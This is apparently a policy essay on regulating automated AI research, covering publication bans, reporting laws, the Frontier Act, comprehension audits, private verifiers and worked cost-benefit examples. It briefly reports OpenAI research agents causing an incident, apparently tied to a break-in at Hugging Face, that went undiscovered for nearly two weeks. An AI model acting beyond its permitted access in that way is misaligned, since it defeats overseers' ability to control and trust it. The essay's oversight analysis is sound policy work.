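Open inquiry is valuable whether or not the US Constitution protects it. Cryptographers trust a cipher partly because strangers have tried and failed to break it, and the Bernstein majority noted that published source code lets other scientists run such tests. AI research needs the same outside testing. If a company claims that a new training method makes its models honest, outsiders can properly check the claim only if they know the method and can repeat it.

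Partial openness allows some checking. In *Untangling AI Openness*, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) coin the term "open spectrum AI" because systems called open source are public only to some degree. Researchers can test a published model for bad behaviour without knowing how its developer trained it, but they can't tell whether the training method would work on the next model.

A ban on publishing alone would do the most damage to this kind of checking. Universities depend on publication, so they would largely abandon the subject. Frontier developers already keep many of their methods secret and could continue in private. Knowledge would concentrate in a few companies and algorithms would keep improving, so the ban would not achieve its supporters' aim.

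Yudkowsky and Soares's proposal avoids much of this problem by banning the companies' research too. If enforcement worked, nobody could pull further ahead. But the companies would still have years of unpublished methods that outsiders could no longer legally rediscover, and they would know more than the public about the models already in use.

Wartime physics offers evidence for both sides. In 1940, physicists led by Leo Szilard withheld results that might have helped Germany build an atomic bomb. According to a history cited by Mark and Scher, one of the unpublished papers showed that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists measured graphite incorrectly, rejected it and turned to heavy water, which they never got enough of. Secrecy may therefore have slowed a dangerous project considerably, but it also left the knowledge with one government, which built and used the bomb.

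The ban would also slow the safety research needed to lift it. Methods for making AI safer are often training methods that can also make it more capable. If officials usually refused to allow them, safety researchers would take longer to build the record of success that Scher and colleagues require before the restrictions are lifted.

Supporters of the ban reply that society already restricts research that endangers other people. For example, only two laboratories in the world may hold live smallpox virus, and the World Health Organization must approve their experiments with it. This is a good reply to the claim that scientists may investigate whatever they like. However, the virus's genetic sequence is public, so the example supports limits on dangerous experiments much better than a ban on publishing ideas. Nuclear secrecy is a closer precedent for a publication ban, but it covers a technology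 whose destructive power nobody disputes.

### Rules for companies' automated research

Most rules on companies' automated research would leave scientific freedom almost intact. If a law required the largest developers to always have someone who can stop any group of research agents, or limited how many chips those agents could use at once, the developers' scientists could still ask any question, test their ideas and publish the results. The law would restrict the scale and supervision of an industrial process, as safety rules do in a chemical plant. A company that publishes neither its methods nor its results also can't easily argue that such limits deprive the public of knowledge.

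The objection would be relevant again if a rule on pipelines depended on the research subject. If agents could study safety but not efficiency, officials would be deciding which questions a company may investigate. Requiring a licence for each project would have the faults the judges found in Bernstein's case unless the law set clear criteria, short deadlines and a right of appeal to a court. AI agents are also becoming ordinary scientific instruments, so a rule that applied to a university laboratory would restrict research there much as a limit on computers would.

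## Proposals that require reporting and audits instead of bans

Lawmakers could limit how a company runs its research agents without limiting what scientists study, but they don't yet know which limits would help or whether the danger is large enough to justify them. Several proposals would have governments gather evidence first and prepare powers they could use later. Most come from people who think runaway progress is possible but unproven.

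### What companies would report

Chan and colleagues want companies to report standard indicators, which they group by purpose. Figures on research spending and on shortages of computing power or data would help governments judge whether an intelligence explosion is likely. The share of research done by AI and the pace of algorithmic progress would help them notice one starting. Information on which high-stakes research decisions involve AI systems, and who oversees those systems, would help them judge whether people still have control.

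The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, wants much of the same information but opposes a law that would force companies to publish it. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) recommend that companies publish research figures voluntarily. The law would require companies to publish how they manage risks and how they want their models to behave. Congress would also require incident reports and protect whistleblowers.

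Without a reporting requirement, each company would decide whether to disclose the spending figures that the economic models lack. Anthropic and OpenAI already publish some research statistics, but a company has less reason to do so if the figures might lead to new rules. Requiring companies to report confidentially would avoid much of the commercial harm of disclosure. The United States briefly had such a requirement. In January 2024 the government used the Defense Production Act, a law that lets it direct industry for national defence, to collect information on frontier models privately. It proposed a permanent rule that September but never finalised it.

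According to Fist and colleagues, the AI Incident Reporting Act, which House members introduced in June 2026, would require a report on an internal model that "when unprompted, has demonstrated the ability to materially accelerate or automate" AI development. The bill comes close to treating research automation as a separate category, but it imposes a reporting duty instead of a ban. The word "unprompted" could exclude most of the relevant cases, because a company's agents speed up research mainly by doing what the staff ask. Read strictly, the clause might not cover Claude's assigned work at Anthropic.

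### The Frontier Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the Frontier Act in July 2026. Its duties grow with a developer's size, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Companies in the higher tiers must also meet all the lower tiers' requirements.

| Tier | Which companies | Main duties |
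|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model at release; report serious safety incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety plan; undergo a yearly outside audit; register; send the Commerce Department regular summaries of risks from internal use |
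| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years | Hire a government-licensed verifier to assess its safety measures continuously |

Policy Gradients, a newsletter of the Foundation for American Innovation, explains that a large developer's auditor would certify only that the company had followed its chosen plan. A very large developer's verifier would decide whether the plan and the safeguards were good enough. Under the text of the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), verifiers could see unredacted records, would report at least every six months, and would have to examine internal use as well as released models.

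Under the bill, safeguards are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given how likely and how large each is. A verifier would therefore need to estimate probabilities that experts dispute. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk closely follows California's, so faster research would not count as a risk in itself.

Fist and colleagues point out that neither California's nor New York's law would have required OpenAI to disclose the break-in at Hugging Face. The Frontier Act probably would have, because it makes any loss of control over a frontier model reportable, even if no one is hurt.

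If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend its development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90. The Secretary could renew a final order only after making a new finding. The company could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order.

The bill would also stop states from adding new duties on catastrophic-risk reporting, audits and incidents. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte presents this as a way to avoid a patchwork of rules. Supporters of regulation would give up the states' freedom to go further in exchange for audits that neither California nor New York requires. They would also have to accept that the official in charge could raise the threshold of 10^26 operations but not lower it, even though better algorithms let companies train equally capable models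 with less computing power each year.

The FRONTIER Act has three Republican and two Democratic sponsors and was in committee in September, according to LegiScan. Unless Congress passes the bill before January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Audits of what researchers understand

A regulator can learn from reports how much research AI is doing, but not when a company should stop. Bodkin and colleagues raise this objection against metrics such as the efficiency of algorithms and staff opinions, which also tend to show a change only after it has happened. The comprehension audits they proposed in October 2026 include a stopping point for each piece of work.

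An audit might cover a finished experiment, a new training dataset or the results of hundreds of AI agent runs. The people responsible would answer questions together, in something like a thesis defence. If nobody in the group understood some key aspect, the group would have to pause that work and any release that depended on it until the problem was fixed. A team that failed repeatedly would lose permission to release anything and have to undo the affected releases. Teams could appeal.

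The audits would slow research, since a company that ran far more of it than its staff could explain would risk frequent stoppages. But a team might understand everything it did and still move very fast, so the audits address the loss of understanding better than the loss of time. Bodkin and colleagues know of no published safety regime that works this way, so nobody can say how often competent teams would fail. They want companies to adopt the audits and embed auditors in their offices.

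### Preparing governments to act

Reports are useful only if officials can interpret them. Fist and colleagues want Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing office, at least $84 million a year. That would pay for a staff of 184, some of whom would work inside frontier developers. They say that managing a response to automated research would probably need much more. The $84 million is about 0.25% of Anthropic's revenue in the year to September.

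CAISI's budget is one of the plan's 23 recommendations, which were chosen to be worthwhile even if automated research proves harmless. The plan aims to prevent serious and irreversible harm without slowing the use of existing AI, penalising cautious companies or creating an agency that is easy to misuse. If automated research later crossed a danger threshold, which the plan does not set, the government would encourage companies to move chips and staff from the riskiest work to safety research or serving customers. The plan also includes tighter controls on chip exports and more electricity for data centres. These measures fit its aim of keeping the United States ahead, but the extra electricity could also power more automated research.

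*Radical Optionality* (2026), an essay by Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, gives the general theory behind such plans. Winter is also one of Chan's co-authors. Winter and Bullock argue that governments should avoid overregulation for now while building the knowledge, staff and legal powers to regulate well if AI becomes dangerous. They reject a precautionary approach, which would restrict AI until developers could show it was safe, partly because it gives little guidance on what to restrict. Their proposals include reporting, audits, whistleblower protection, better model security and conditional rules, which take effect only if a specified event occurs.

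The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, wants Congress to set up a joint committee of senators and representatives. Its proposal, *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, calls the potential threat from automated research significant and urgent enough for decisive action. A joint committee could bring together work that Congress now divides among committees, since the Frontier Act alone went to two in the House.

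Such bodies have a poor record. Earlier working groups and new committees on AI produced road maps and basic proposals but no major laws, according to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*. In 2011 Congress created a joint committee to reduce the deficit and promised a quick vote on any plan it produced, but its members never agreed on one. A new committee would be most useful if it could subpoena companies' records, because it could then gather evidence even if it never agreed on a bill.

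### Dean Ball's case for private auditors

In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* (Hyperdimensional, February 2026), Ball supports the disclosure laws in California and New York but opposes detailed government standards for security, testing or explaining how models work. He doubts that policymakers could design good standards yet and thinks trying would probably make companies' practices worse. He also expects more advanced AI to change what standards can achieve and what people want from them.

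He argues that disclosure without verification has little value. Investors trust a public company's accounts because independent firms audit them, using standards that a private body writes under federal oversight. AI companies have to publish safety plans, but no trusted institution checks whether they follow the plans. Within a day of OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex, the campaign group The Midas Project accused the company of breaking California's law, and the two sides could only argue about it online.

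Ball proposes that private organisations, supervised by federal agencies, check whether companies keep their own promises. An insurer could require the check before covering a developer, so the scheme might not need a law. He roughly estimates that financial audits cost public companies less than 0.1% of their revenue on average. He also accepts embedded evaluators and incident disclosure.

Under Ball's proposal, verifiers would check only whether a company keeps its promises, so they couldn't object to weak ones. Ball hopes that verifiers would help the industry develop better standards, but companies would have little reason to adopt strict standards if their rivals did not. The Frontier Act avoids this problem by having verifiers judge whether the largest companies' safeguards are adequate. That requires the kind of technical standard that Ball doubts anyone can write yet.

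Ball is a former White House adviser and, according to Persuasion, was the main staff drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. He published this position before joining OpenAI, so the job can't be the reason for it, although the company may benefit from his scepticism about government standards. In February he also disclosed a small stake in an AI insurance start-up, which could gain from an insurance-based system.

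The September accord between President Trump and the AI companies is weaker than Ball's proposal. It relies largely on voluntary measures, including internal and external safety auditors, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which Ball has advised, wants mandatory audits for all frontier developers.

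### When an unproven danger justifies a rule

People buy fire insurance without proof that their house will burn down. A rule against an uncertain danger can be worthwhile for the same reason, depending on what it costs and how much harm it prevents. Suppose the danger would cause a loss L with probability p. A rule that removes a share e of that loss saves p × e × L on average. It is worth its cost C if the saving is larger, so it breaks even at:

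p = C / (eL)

The figures in the table are invented, and only show how the formula works.

| Rule | Cost | Share of loss removed | Break-even if the loss is $1 trillion | Break-even if the loss is $100 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting | $50 million | 1% | 0.5% | 0.005% |
| Ban | $200 billion | 50% | 40% | 0.4% |

If the loss is $1 trillion, someone who puts the danger at 5% should support reporting and oppose a ban. Even with a year of the proposed CAISI budget added to its cost, reporting would break even at about 1.3%. To defeat a reporting rule, a critic therefore has to show that an explosion is extremely unlikely, not just unlikely, or that reporting would achieve almost nothing. If reporting removed only 0.01% of the loss, its break-even point would rise to 50%.

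The right-hand column shows why this doesn't persuade supporters of a ban. If the loss could be a hundred times larger, as it would be if AI killed most people, a ban breaks even at a 0.4% chance of that loss. Opponents can reply that $200 billion greatly underestimates the cost of delaying new medicines and economic growth. If a ban cost $5 trillion, it would need a 10% chance of the larger loss to break even.

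### Whether the probabilities mean anything

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject policies that depend on estimates like these. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that forecasters have no sound way of estimating p. An insurer can count past fires, but there are no past AI catastrophes to count. Physicists can calculate the chance of an asteroid strike from a tested theory, but no such theory exists for AI. That leaves personal judgement, and experts' judgements differ enormously. For very rare events, nobody can check whether a forecaster who says 1% is more accurate than one who says 0.01%.

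With the formula, anyone can justify almost any rule by assuming a large enough loss, as the right-hand column shows. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor add that drastic rules designed to stop uncontrollable superintelligence would do harm if AI turned out to be more like electricity or the internet. Restricting powerful models to a few companies, for example, would concentrate power and leave society less able to cope with ordinary accidents and misuse.

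Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strong against a ban but weak against a reporting rule. To justify a ban, a lawmaker needs some confidence that p is above 40%, or that the loss would be enormous, and no one has good enough evidence for either. To support a reporting rule, she only needs to doubt that the danger is negligible. Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to reduce uncertainty about AI, which reporting would do. They would have more reason to object if officials treated the reports as evidence of a danger that the figures did not show.

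### From reporting to licensing

Some opponents worry that reporting would become the first step towards licensing, because a government that already had a list of developers, thresholds and inspectors would need only a short amendment to start refusing permission. Clark supports the measures in *Radical Optionality* but shares part of this concern in *Import AI 456*, noting that a determined government can often make a legal power far more forceful than its drafters intended.

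The Frontier Act gives this worry some basis. A large developer could not develop or operate a frontier model without filing a yearly statement and paying a fee. But the statement would cover only details such as the company's owners, addresses and contacts, and the provision lists no grounds for refusing it. The requirement therefore works as a register rather than a licence, which would let officials judge the work itself. The emergency orders come closer to licensing, because the Secretary could keep renewing a suspension, though each renewal would need a new finding that a court could review.

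Heavier rules could also follow if there were no reporting. Fist and colleagues argue that if automated research caused visible harm, the public would demand action, and politicians with no information would be more likely to adopt crude measures such as a ban on new data centres. Reporting rules can also fade away, as the 2024 one did. A law could reduce the risk of reporting leading to heavier rules by expiring after a few years unless Congress renewed it, and by requiring a new vote before anyone could use the register to refuse permission.

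### Gaming the measures

Companies will have a reason to manipulate any figure that brings extra duties. If a law limited the share of computing power used by AI agents, a company could record the agents' work as experiments. If it counted AI-written code, engineers could retype a few lines and claim joint authorship. Standard definitions would help, but research methods change quickly and officials would struggle to keep the definitions current.

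Comprehension audits would be harder to game because the auditors choose what to examine. But a company could still assign someone to study each project and rehearse the answers. That person might understand the work without having influenced it, and auditors would not notice this unless they also asked who had made the main decisions.

Ball himself worries that industry might capture the verifiers, or that verification might become box-checking. Financial auditing, his model, has failed in this way before. Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of the energy company Enron until shortly before it collapsed in 2001, while earning large consulting fees from it. Congress then created a board to inspect the auditors. Under the Frontier Act, developers would hire their own verifiers, who would want to keep the business. Congress's audit office would report each year on whether verifiers were independent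 of the industry. The government could also revoke a verifier's licence if a model it had approved proved unsafe, but doing so after a catastrophe would not undo the harm.

### Whether the information would come in time

A more basic objection from supporters of a ban is that reports would arrive too late. In his 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that there would be no agreed signal that it was time to act, because experts would still be arguing about what the evidence meant. The dispute over METR's finding at Anthropic partly supports his argument. Chan and colleagues, who favour reporting, accept that an explosion would outpace normal lawmaking and that the chance to act might be lost once it began.

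The Frontier Act's timetable could let reports arrive too late. Companies would send summaries of internal risk every three months by default. If research ran at ten times today's pace, each summary would cover as much progress as now takes two and a half years. The 72-hour period for reporting an incident starts only when the company has reason to believe one has happened, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover what its agents had done in July.

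How much this matters depends on the size of the loss. This example uses the invented figures again, with a 10% chance that the danger is real, and assumes that reports would show for certain whether it is. If the possible loss is $1 trillion, banning now costs $150 billion more than it saves on average. Waiting, and banning only if the reports reveal a real danger, is worth up to $30 billion on average, and it covers the cost of reporting even if the reports have only a 1 in 500 chance of arriving in time. If the possible loss is $100 trillion, waiting is better than banning now only if that chance is above 96%. Someone who believes in the larger loss, and believes that a ban costing $200 billion would work, can therefore consistently reject reporting as a substitute.

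Lawmakers can shorten the delay by deciding in advance what a report will trigger. Comprehension audits do this for individual projects, and the Frontier Act's emergency powers do it for a model that is about to cause a catastrophe. A trigger based on the pace of research would respond most directly to an intelligence explosion, but it would require measuring how much research has sped up. METR, with months of access to one cooperative company, could only place that speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times. Embedded evaluators with continuous access would narrow that range sooner than quarterly summaries could, and they could tell officials about a sudden change within days.
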